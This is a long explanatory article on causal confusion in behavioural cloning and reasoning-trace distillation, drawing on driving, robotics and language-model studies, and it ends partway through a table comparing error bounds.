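# Causal confusion when language models learn from a teacher's reasoning traces

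## Imitation learning, distillation and the question they share

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper. Since about 2022, the teacher's output has often included the working it writes out before it answers, which is sometimes many pages long. This working is called a reasoning trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a trace as a sequence of intermediate steps followed by a final answer. This definition does not require the steps to be correct or the answer to depend on them.

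Students trained this way often get better at solving problems and also write more like the teacher. It is not obvious how the two changes are related. A student may have learned to reason, in the sense that it produces each step because that step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Or it may have learned to produce text that resembles reasoning, and either reach its answers in some other way or fail to reach them.

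There is some evidence for each view. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school mathematicians, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from 5 to 17 of the 30 problems. It also began to write "Wait, but" and "Alternatively", much as its teacher does, but copying phrases probably doesn't explain the twelve additional correct answers. In contrast, *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that a student's traces grew from an average of 7,148 to 8,361 tokens (words or pieces of words) after it trained on demonstrations. The growth came largely from attempts that ended in a wrong answer, whose average length rose from 9,406 to 12,477 tokens. The paper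 interprets this as the student copying the verbosity of its examples rather than reasoning more deeply. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns more generally that training on expert solutions can produce superficial imitation or memorisation.

Reading the student's text more closely does not show which feature of the teacher's traces it learned. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used a series of teachers that ranged from one that thinks at length to one that answers briefly. As the teachers became briefer, the students used fewer hesitation words and also wrote shorter solutions, so the outputs could not show which of the two features the students had learned.

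Researchers who train robots and driving systems encountered a similar problem earlier and named it causal confusion. In causal confusion, a copied policy fails because it relies on a feature that is correlated with the expert's action but does not cause it. Their version is easier to examine because the failure is visible in the system's behavior, as when a car leaves the road.

### Copying an expert's actions

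A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning on a record of an expert at work. For each moment t, the record pairs an observation X_t, such as a camera image, with the expert's action A_t, such as a turn of the wheel. Training adjusts the policy to reduce a loss function, which measures the gap between the policy's prediction from X_t and the expert's action A_t. The loss is typically squared error for a continuous action like steering and cross-entropy for a choice among a few buttons. The method needs no reward signal, and the learner never has to act while it trains.

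The usual check is to measure the policy's prediction error on held-out demonstrations. A low error means the policy predicts the expert well in situations the expert got into. Once the policy is driving, though, its own actions determine what it sees next. If it drifts a little towards the kerb, the camera records an image that a careful driver would rarely have recorded, and the held-out error doesn't measure what the policy does there. This difference between the inputs seen in training and those seen in use is called distributional shift.

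A policy with lower error on held-out demonstrations can still perform worse when it acts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports a result from an earlier experiment in which two policies with the same architecture learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both saw the road from above, but only one also received the car's recent path. That policy had a lower validation error on held-out demonstrations, 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, however, it covered a distance of 145 against the other's 269 and collided almost twice as often, though the collision counts vary a good deal.

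In the worst case, a policy that makes one error never returns to familiar states and errs on every remaining step. In a task of T steps, a first error at step t then leads to T − t + 1 errors in total. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar states, summing over all the steps gives an expected total of at most about εT²/2 errors. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, state the general result as a gap of order εT², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the gap. A policy that can recover, like a driver who steers back to the middle of the lane, does far better. A well-known remedy from control research is DAgger, in which the expert shows what to do in the states that the learner reaches.

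### A reasoning trace as a demonstration

Distillation on traces fits the same description. The teacher is the expert, and one trace is one demonstration. The observation, which Song and Zheng call the state, is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The environment is very simple, since each action only adds one token to the observation. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) train models to operate a web browser, and they use the term behaviour cloning for fine-tuning on a teacher's demonstrations.

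The usual training method is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT: further training of a model to predict the next token of fixed example texts. For a question q and a teacher's trace with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the student's parameters, and y_{<t} for all the tokens before position t. At each position the student assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token the teacher wrote. If that probability is 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss; if it is 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. Training adjusts θ to reduce the sum of this loss over all the traces.

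The formula weights every token equally, whether it carries the result of a calculation or is the word "Wait", so the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability dominate the loss. In Ishmam and Marino's experiments, a teacher rewrote the failed steps of a web agent, and the tokens of the corrected action carried only a few percent of the loss. Most of the rest fell on the teacher's explanation. Ishmam and Marino caution that the low-probability passages mix the teacher's style with its reasoning, so not all of that loss comes from wording.

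The formula also uses a single trace as the target, but *RASFT* (2026) points out that an expert's trajectory is only one possible path to a solution. The formula therefore penalizes a student for every departure from that trace, even if the student would have taken an equally valid path.

The loss depends only on the probability the student gives to the teacher's token, not on how the student arrives at that probability. For example, a trace might multiply 17 by 24 by working out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then adding them to get 408. One student may predict 408 by adding 340 and 68, while another may recall the product from earlier training using only the question. If both give 408 a probability of 0.99, their loss at that token is identical.

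The two students may behave differently in use, when the earlier tokens y_{<t} are the student's own text rather than the teacher's, as they always were in training. Suppose the student writes 58 for 17 × 4. The teacher never made that mistake, so its trace doesn't show how to continue. The student that adds will now write 398, having reasoned correctly from a wrong number. The student that recalls may still write 408, which is right but doesn't follow from its working. A third student that had learned to check its products would go back and correct the 58. All three could have low loss on the teacher's traces.

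### Correlation, cause and intervention

An everyday example introduces the terms needed to tell such learners apart. A girl watches her father leave for work each morning. He wears boots on exactly the days when he takes an umbrella. Boots and umbrella are correlated, meaning that knowing about one helps predict the other, but neither causes the other. He reads the weather forecast at breakfast, and a forecast of rain makes him do both. The forecast is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated. If his daughter cannot see the forecast, it is a hidden confounder.

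From watching her father, the girl could form the rule "take an umbrella when wearing boots". It would predict him perfectly as long as his mornings stayed the same. To find out whether the boots matter, she has to intervene, which means setting a variable from outside and so cutting its link to its usual causes. She might persuade him to put the boots on when the forecast is dry, and he would then leave without the umbrella. This intervention is written do(boots = on). If rain is forecast one day in four, then p(umbrella | boots = on) is 1, because she only ever sees boots on wet days. But p(umbrella | do(boots = on)) is 1/4, the same as p(umbrella), because putting the boots on doesn't change the forecast.

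Behavioural cloning estimates the first of these probabilities. That is good enough for predicting the father, until the day the girl dresses herself. Her boots then depend on her own habits, and under the rule she goes out without an umbrella whenever she has put on other shoes. The boots are a nuisance correlate, an input that predicts the expert's action in the training data but does not influence it. In de Haan and colleagues' example, it is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. They treat the shift from training to use as an intervention on the observations. On that account, a policy that relies only on the true causes of the expert's actions keeps working after the shift, while one that relies on a correlate may not.

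A student trained on a fixed collection of traces is in the same position as the girl before she interferes with anything. The traces contain many correlations between one stretch of text and the next, but they don't show what the teacher would have written if someone had changed the earlier stretch.

### From short rationales to long traces

The traces in early work were explanations of a few sentences, usually called rationales. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, prompted GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to think step by step. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer and trained much smaller students on them by next-token prediction. A 6.7-billion-parameter student reached 33% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, against 15% for the same model trained on answers alone. On the harder problems of GSM8K the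 scores were close, at 6.8% and 6.1%, and on a test of common sense the student trained on rationales did worse, at 57% against 76%. Ho and colleagues also noted that their filter checked only the answer, so faulty rationales that happened to reach the correct one could enter the training data.

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) used the teacher's rationale as an additional training target, so that after training the student could predict the answer without writing a rationale. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, had the student write its rationale before answering, but feared that it would take a shortcut from question to answer and ignore the rationale. They had examined 100 rationales from GPT-3 and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer, so a student lost little by ignoring rationales like these.

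Long reasoning traces increased the scale of distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers to the problems it tries. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the model wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem, checking its work and changing course along the way. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 samples from it, using SFT and no reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a Qwen model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation scored 47.0%.

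A trace of that length is a severe test of the worst-case bound. If a student had a one-in-a-thousand chance, at each token, of making an error it could not undo, it would complete 8,793 tokens without one about once in 6,600 attempts. DeepSeek's larger students solve most AIME problems, so such errors must be much rarer than that, perhaps because the students have also learned to correct their mistakes. The gains differ between tasks, however. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

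In November 2026, Kim and colleagues described distilling long traces into small models as the main approach. Developers can use public collections of machine-written traces, which they typically cut off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026). But *MI-Distillation* (2026) reports that long traces often bring small students limited gains and can help them less than concise rationales do, and *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that students can inherit unnecessarily long reasoning from a teacher. Some researchers have moved towards training students on text that the students write themselves. In on-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng survey, the teacher scores or corrects the student's own attempts. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) builds its training traces by refining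 such attempts.

The companies with the strongest closed models have been making their traces harder to collect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a reduction of roughly 90 to 99% in harvested data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) gave an experimental reason for guarding the exact text. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) recounts that, after SFT and a light round of reinforcement learning, students trained on exact traces for coding and defensive security work outperformed students trained on high-level summaries. The useful part that summaries leave out could be the intermediate steps, the habit of checking and backtracking, or simply the format of a long answer. Comparing traces with summaries cannot separate these, because a summary removes all of them.

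## How a policy copied from an expert comes to rely on the wrong inputs

Showing a learner more of what the expert could see can, surprisingly, make it perform worse. In the central example of de Haan and colleagues, which is imagined, two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives images of the view through the windscreen and of the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver presses the brake. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both networks reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

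The light helps A during training only because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. Suppose 1,000 recorded frames contain ten stretches of braking, each ten frames long, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver braked in the frame before. The light is then on in 100 frames, and the driver is braking in 90 of them. The rule "brake when the light is on" is right in 980 of the 1,000 frames. Ten of the 20 errors are on the frame just after a stretch ends, when the rule calls for braking slightly too long. The other ten are on the first frame of each stretch, when a pedestrian has just stepped out but the light is still off, so the rule doesn't call for braking.

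Those ten frames barely affect the score, but they determine how the car drives. When network A is in control, the light comes on only if the network brakes. The light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

### Why the correlate holds in the recordings and breaks in use

De Haan and colleagues explain causal confusion, which they also call causal misidentification, with a causal graph. Some factors of the observation X_t, such as the pedestrian, cause the expert's action A_t. The rest, such as the brake light, are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action together form a variable Z_t, which influences every factor of X_t and also influences A_t through the factors that the expert responds to. Z_t is therefore a confounder. If a pedestrian was ahead and the driver was braking at time t − 1, then at time t the light is on, the pedestrian is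 probably still there, and the driver is probably still braking.

Held-out demonstrations come from the same expert, so Z_t connects the light to the brake in them too, and the validation error stays low. Once the learner acts, the previous action in Z_t is the learner's own, so the light tracks the learner's braking instead of the expert's.

In the graph, the intervention do(X_t) removes every arrow leading into X_t, so the light is no longer connected to what the expert would do. In the example above, p(brake | light on) is 0.9, but p(brake | do(light on)) is only 0.1, the overall frequency of braking, because switching on the light doesn't cause a pedestrian to be in the road. As in the boots and umbrella example, behavioural cloning fits the conditional probability, although the learner needs the interventional one.

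De Haan and colleagues also prove that a learner needs the right graph to get these interventional probabilities right. Suppose the learner's model gives the same p(A | do(X)) as the expert's for every observation and every action. With the arrows into X removed, a factor is independent of the action exactly when no arrow runs from it to the action. Two models that agree on every intervention must therefore agree on which factors have arrows to the action. The proof assumes that the observation is already separated into factors, and that the probabilities contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. The right graph is necessary but not sufficient, since a policy can use the right inputs and still respond to them badly.

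### Adding the previous action to five control tasks

De Haan and colleagues tested this idea by adding a nuisance correlate, the previous action, to the learner's input in five standard tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Experts trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. In the confounded version of each task, the previous action appeared as an extra number in the input or, in the Atari games, as a digit drawn on the screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number and the Atari screens were unchanged. Both versions used the same network architectures and demonstrations.

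All the policies reached an error close to zero on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the original policies' reward rose towards the expert's. The confounded policies, which received an extra input, needed many more demonstrations to get there, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy earned less reward than the original even though its validation loss was lower, so the extra input had not made the expert harder to predict.

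MountainCar also shows why more careful statistics on the recordings may not help. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The added previous action shared 0.65 bits with the expert's present action, more than one of the true causes (0.38) and nearly as much as the other (0.71). Standard methods for finding causes in passive data would then test whether each factor still carries information once Z_t is known. All three values dropped below 0.03 bits, including those of the true causes, because the previous state and action determine the present state in MountainCar. A method that relied on those values would find no causes of the expert's action.

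Because these experiments isolate the effect of one input, they are good evidence that a visible past action can ruin a cloned policy. They are weaker evidence that this happens in practice, because the researchers added the correlated input themselves.

### A driving history that improves prediction and worsens driving

De Haan and colleagues used the Grand Theft Auto V result described earlier, from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), as a case where the problem had not been introduced deliberately. The game's navigation system acted as the expert and supplied 2.5 million training frames. Each policy saw a camera image and an overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians, then chose among nine actions that combined a direction (left, straight or right) with a speed (fast, slow or stopping). Some policies also saw the car's recent path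 drawn into the overhead view. In testing, the game's driver took over whenever the car had been stuck for 30 seconds, and Wang and colleagues recorded the average distance between these interventions.

| Overhead view | Recent path shown | Held-out perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
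| Facing the direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

The perplexity that Wang and colleagues report is an average negative log-likelihood, so it can fall below 1. If the logarithms are natural, 0.834 means that the policy typically gave the expert's action a probability of about 43%, and 0.989 means about 37%. De Haan and colleagues reproduced only the first pair of rows, but the north-up view shows the same reversal.

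The policies with history did better on demonstrations they had never seen, so the overfitting to the expert's data that Wang and colleagues blamed can't be overfitting in the usual sense. The recordings also included some mistakes, because the researchers disturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds to capture recoveries. De Haan and colleagues took the result as strong evidence that causal misidentification is common in realistic settings. The result fits their account well, but the experiment did not test which part of the input determined the policy's actions. Adding a road map to the overhead view also shortened the distance between interventions, to 219 and 214, but made the held-out perplexity slightly worse. An extra input can therefore harm driving without improving prediction, so not every decline in driving after adding an input needs the same explanation.

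### Repeating the last action

A car's recent path reveals what the driver has just been doing, so a policy trained to imitate the driver can work out the previous action and predict the same one again. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and argued that it accounts for many reported cases of causal confusion. They expected it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can easily recover past actions from its observations. A single still frame would often not reveal the past action, and copying that action would predict little if the expert's actions changed unpredictably from step to step. In the closely related inertia problem, which Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a driving policy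 that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the copycat problem with a car at a traffic light. Suppose the car is already standing still before the start of a 100-frame recording. The driver brakes for the first 60 frames, then the light turns green and the driver presses the throttle for the last 40. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in 99 frames and wrong only at the switch from brake to throttle.

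A policy that copies the last action also has a low loss. Suppose the correct action changes in 1% of frames, and the policy gives a probability of 0.99 to repeating the last action and 0.01 to changing it. Its average cross-entropy is then about 0.056 per frame. A second policy that uses the traffic light and gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 in every frame has an average loss of about 0.105, nearly twice as high, so the copying policy is better by the measure used in training.

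If both policies drive by always taking their most probable action, the second sets off when the light turns green. The first starts at a standstill with the brake on, keeps braking, and never moves. If it instead sampled its actions from its own probabilities, it would pull away after about 100 frames on average, whatever the colour of the light.

A policy that read the light perfectly would get all 100 frames right, so training allows a better solution than repeating the previous action. But once a policy has learned to repeat, only one frame in 100 still does much to train it to use the light.

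Wen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in six simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They hid the velocities, so the learner saw only joint positions. It could estimate the velocities it needed from two consecutive observations, but it could also infer the last action from them. To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its nine previous actions alone, once on the expert's behaviour and once on the learner's. The learner was more predictable in all six tasks. In Hopper, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the learner, and in Humanoid it was 0.69 and 0.018. In tasks where the learner's actions were more predictable relative to the expert's, its reward tended to be a smaller fraction of the expert's.

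That pattern across six tasks can't show by itself that copying caused the poor rewards, because a robot that has stopped moving is very predictable whatever stopped it. The recorded behaviour is stronger evidence. Some clones in HalfCheetah, which simulates a running animal, never moved from their resting position, much like the car at the light. A clone in Walker2d fell over because it kept its right knee extended when it needed to bend it.

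The rewards themselves are less tidy than the name "copycat" might suggest:

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1336 |

The second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, presumably because knowing the velocity helped more than copying the previous action hurt. The best evidence that copying did harm is that the reward rose above the two-observation score in all six tasks when Wen and colleagues trained policies to discard surplus information about the previous action. The error on held-out demonstrations also rose. In Walker2d, the reward went from 592 to 1,296.

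### Three symptoms

These experiments suggest three symptoms of causal confusion. The policy performs worse when it receives more information. Its predictions of the expert's actions stay as accurate or improve while its performance falls. When the correlate and the expert's real reasons would lead to different actions, the policy follows the correlate, as when a car waits at a green light because it has been waiting.

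The symptoms of causal confusion are not equally informative. De Haan and colleagues call harm from extra information the give-away symptom, but Wen and colleagues' rewards show that it can be absent when the same input carries both a shortcut and something the learner needs. Prediction and performance can also diverge without added information. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies for a simulated robot arm on four versions of the same input that differed only in numerical scale. The training and validation errors were nearly the same, but the success rates differed substantially.

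Behaviour that follows the correlate is the most specific of the three symptoms, but also the hardest to establish. Establishing it requires changing the correlate without changing the real causes, or finding a situation where this happens.

### Histories and body sensors in recent robots

Adding history to a robot policy's input can still make it perform worse, even though robot policies have changed a great deal since 2020. Park and Levine trained policies on a continuous stream of new demonstrations from a scripted expert, so the policies could not overfit to a fixed set. A policy that also saw the previous 24 states fitted the demonstrations better than one that saw only the present state, but it could perform worse. Park and Levine suggest that the policy may be copying its last action, or that the larger input may leave it more exposed to unfamiliar situations. They don't decide between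 these explanations, and some researchers doubt that the failure is causal.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found a similar result on a real two-armed robot, in tasks that cannot be done reliably without memory. When the robot had to put two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button, a policy that saw only the current observation succeeded in 40% of trials, and one that also saw past observations succeeded in 25%. Adding past observations also lowered success from 11.1% to zero in a search through drawers for a key, but raised it in the other two tasks, from zero to 5% and from 6.5% to 21%.

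Success rates this low allow only a rough comparison, but the mistakes show how the policy with history went wrong. In the marshmallow task, it sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or went back for more after a successful grasp. It was repeating the order of events in the demonstrations regardless of what the camera showed.

Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the failure to poor coverage, because the demonstrations contain only a tiny part of the histories a robot can produce. When they gave the policy many more demonstrations of a mug-swapping task, it performed as well as the method they had designed to avoid the problem. They also found that action chunking, in which the policy predicts a run of future actions at once, reduces the problem. In a simulated task that required entering a password, shortening the run from 50 actions to 10 greatly reduced the success of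 the policy with history, but had little effect on a policy that received its progress through the task as an input. Chunking plausibly helps because the last action predicts the next one well but the fiftieth poorly.

In one design, however, no amount of data removes the shortcut. Guo and colleagues study a robot whose large base model stays fixed while a small module learns to correct it. When the base model goes wrong, a human operator takes over, and the module learns from the difference between the two actions:

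$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b$$

Here a_h is the operator's action and a_b is the base model's. The robot then executes a_b plus the module's correction Δ. If the module also receives a_b as an input, its training error is

$$\Delta - \Delta^* = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that copies the operator directly and outputs a_b + Δ. Because the module receives a_b as input, it can subtract a_b exactly and replace it with any action. Guo and colleagues prove that the two training problems have the same solutions for any data.

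Suppose the base model aims a plug at 10 mm and the operator moves it to 12 mm. A module trained to predict this correction could learn "add 2" or "12 minus whatever the base model proposes", since both fit. If the socket later moves and the base model aims at 20 mm, the first rule puts the plug at 22 mm, but the second puts it at 12 mm because it cancels out the base model's estimate of where the socket is. One solution is to withhold the base model's action from the module.

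This case differs somewhat from the brake light, because a_b is part of the number the module has to predict. Guo and colleagues consider it causal confusion because the base model's proposal had no influence on what the operator did.

Information about the present can also mislead a policy. Many robot policies receive the position of the robot's gripper as well as camera images. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, report that policies with both inputs performed 15.8% worse than policies with vision alone. To find out when this mattered, they had a vision-only policy carry out an assembly task, but let the policy with both inputs take over for ten time steps. The swap made little difference during a steady movement, but success dropped noticeably when the robot had to change its motion and locate an object. The test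 shows when the camera image has too little influence, which a comparison of overall scores could not show.

Lu and colleagues trace this to the speed of learning. The gripper's position is a short list of numbers that changes clearly as the arm moves, whereas only a few pixels of the image may change. Training reduces the loss faster through the numbers, and the part of the network that processes images learns less. But the gripper's position helps the policy continue a movement without indicating where an object is, so the same input can be useful at one moment and distracting a second later.

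Objects in the background can mislead a policy in a similar way. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching a robot arm to fetch a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations. The demonstrations fit "go to the cup" and "go to the place beside the bowl" equally well. In their tests, a robot trained with existing methods could learn to focus on the bowl, and then failed when the bowl was gone.

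### Robots that ignore their instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In their training data, a scene often comes with only one or a few tasks, so the scene alone indicates what the robot should do. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested these models without instructions. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of trials with instructions and 69.1% without any. For another model, π0.5, success fell from 96.9% to 51.7%.

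They then kept the scenes but changed the instruction to another feasible task. This separates the correlate from the cause, as a test for the third symptom must. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the task it had learned for that scene in 78.6%. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% and the old one in 60.9%. A robot that competently carries out the wrong task is following the scene, whereas failure at an unpractised task might only show a lack of skill. Removing the old task's object raised average success on one set of new instructions from 20% to 40%.

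Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour causal confusion in *CofactVLA*. They call the misleading visual feature a confounder, but in their diagram the image influences the feature and the feature influences the action, so "nuisance correlate" is the closer term here. Unlike a brake light, the scene is something the robot has to look at, because it shows where the objects are. The error is using the scene to decide which task to do.

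Fang and colleagues' results also suggest that the models can use language when only the instruction distinguishes one task from another. In one part of LIBERO, where every task uses the same scene, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.9% of trials with instructions and only 10.0% without them. The correlations in the training data therefore seem to matter more than any general inability to follow instructions. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about large robot datasets, which often combine many separate collections with little variety inside each one. It warns that adding data with the same structure can make a policy generalise worse.

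## Whether the failure concerns causes, unfamiliar inputs or hidden information

Researchers broadly agree that cloned policies often repeat their own past actions, but they disagree about why. De Haan and colleagues blame a mistake about causes. Others blame inputs that were too rare in the demonstrations for the policy to learn the right response. The expert may also have known something the policy cannot observe. The disagreement matters in practice because more demonstrations can make up for rare inputs but usually not for missing information.

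### The objection that nothing is confounded

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. Feedback causes the shift. For example, when a driving policy brakes by mistake, the braking becomes part of its next input and makes it brake again.

Spencer and colleagues' objection depends on what counts as confounding. De Haan and colleagues say that the previous observation and action together confound the present observation and the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues use a textbook definition, in which an observation s and an action a are unconfounded when P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s). This means that setting the observation from outside would lead to the same actions as merely seeing it. They found no true confounder in de Haan and colleagues'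 set-ups, because the learner can observe every variable.

This seems to contradict the brake-light example, where p(brake | light on) was 0.9 and p(brake | do(light on)) was only 0.1. But those probabilities are for the light alone, while the s in the objection is the whole observation, including any pedestrian. If the driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is ahead, the 1,000 frames divide like this:

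| Pedestrian ahead | Brake light | Frames | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 90 | Always |
| Yes | Off | 10 | Always |
| No | On | 10 | Never |
| No | Off | 890 | Never |

When the road is clear and the light is on, the driver never brakes, and this would still be true if someone had switched the light on by hand. The two probabilities of braking are equal in the other rows too, so a learner that fitted all four rows exactly would respond only to pedestrians.

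On this account, the network that relies on the dashboard light fails because it doesn't fit the 20 frames in which the light and the pedestrian indicate different actions. The training data may contain too few of these frames. Or the model may be misspecified, meaning that the set of policies it can represent doesn't include the expert's. In both cases, the remaining error is concentrated in the frames where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cloning would recover the expert's policy.

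That conclusion also requires the demonstrations to contain every relevant combination of inputs, a condition Spencer and colleagues call full support. If the light came on in the same frame as the braking, the two middle rows would be empty, and no number of frames could show whether the driver responds to the pedestrian or to the light. To find out, the learner would need something besides recordings, such as the interventions de Haan and colleagues propose.

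### What each side concedes

Spencer and colleagues accept de Haan and colleagues' point that a confounder the learner cannot observe would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. The confounder would still show up as covariate shift, however.

De Haan and colleagues write that a learner can safely ignore the difference between causes and correlates as long as training and use have the same distribution, so they do not claim that a nuisance correlate does harm on its own. Some of their confounded policies also caught up when trained on many more demonstrations, as the objection predicts. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) note in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* that de Haan's 2019 work assumed a fully observed state and so does not apply to a hidden confounder.

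Much of the dispute is therefore about description. Both sides think that the policy relies on an input that predicts the expert's action but stops being a reliable predictor once the policy acts. "Causal confusion" describes what is wrong with the input, and "covariate shift" explains why the problem didn't show until the policy was in use. Guo and colleagues favor the causal description but call the failure a standing hazard under either name. They add that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another.

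The evidence is also disputed. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including de Haan and colleagues', had reported weak results from cloning, and obtained reasonable performance with stronger optimisation and different model classes. With 25 expert demonstrations, cloning scored −107.8 in MountainCar, where the expert scored −99.6, and 3,258 in Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. These scores support their view that such common benchmarks are too easy to show errors building up. They are weaker evidence about causal confusion, because the relevant comparison is how much worse a policy becomes when it also receives its previous action.

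### How far a small error can spread

The objection is more useful when combined with bounds on how much harm a given error rate can do. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two such bounds for a task with T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps.

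In behavioural cloning, if ε is the cloned policy's error rate on the states the expert visits, the policy's expected total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 1,000, which is the penalty for failing at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the bound therefore guarantees nothing about a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time.

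The result can be that bad because ε is an average, and the errors may all fall on one step. A policy that always errs on the first step of the expert's 1,000-step route and nowhere else has an error rate of 0.001. If it can't recover, it may fail on all 1,000 steps. A policy that instead had a 0.001 chance of going wrong at each step and never recovered would fail on about 368 steps on average.

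Ross and colleagues' other bound uses the error rate ε on the states the learner itself visits. The extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the same T and ε, the bound equals u. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1, and the policy makes about one error in 1,000 steps. If a wrong action leads to ten bad steps before the expert is back on course, the bound is 10. If one wrong action, such as dropping a glass, can ruin the whole run, u can be close to 1,000, and this bound is no better than the first.

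The two bounds define ε differently, so comparing them directly would be misleading. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states may have a far higher rate on the states it reaches itself. Making the second rate small usually requires an interactive expert, as in DAgger. When Spencer and colleagues restate the T²ε bound, they measure ε on the learner's states, whereas Ross and colleagues measure it on the expert's. The inequality remains true, because u can't exceed T, but it no longer describes cloning, whose training error is measured on the expert's states.

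### Easy, hard and in between

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner's model class includes the expert's policy, so enough data can reduce both ε and the bounds to zero.

In the hard regime, the model class does not include the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, so the recordings don't show how to get out of them. Without an interactive expert, the worst-case error grows with T².

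Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these the Goldilocks regime. The learner can't represent the expert's policy exactly, but the expert visits every state that the learner visits, at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio, across states, of how often the learner is in a state to how often the expert is. The extra cost of cloning is then at most min(TCuε, T²ε), with ε again measured on the expert's states.

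| Setting | States used to measure ε | Bound on extra cost | T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 |
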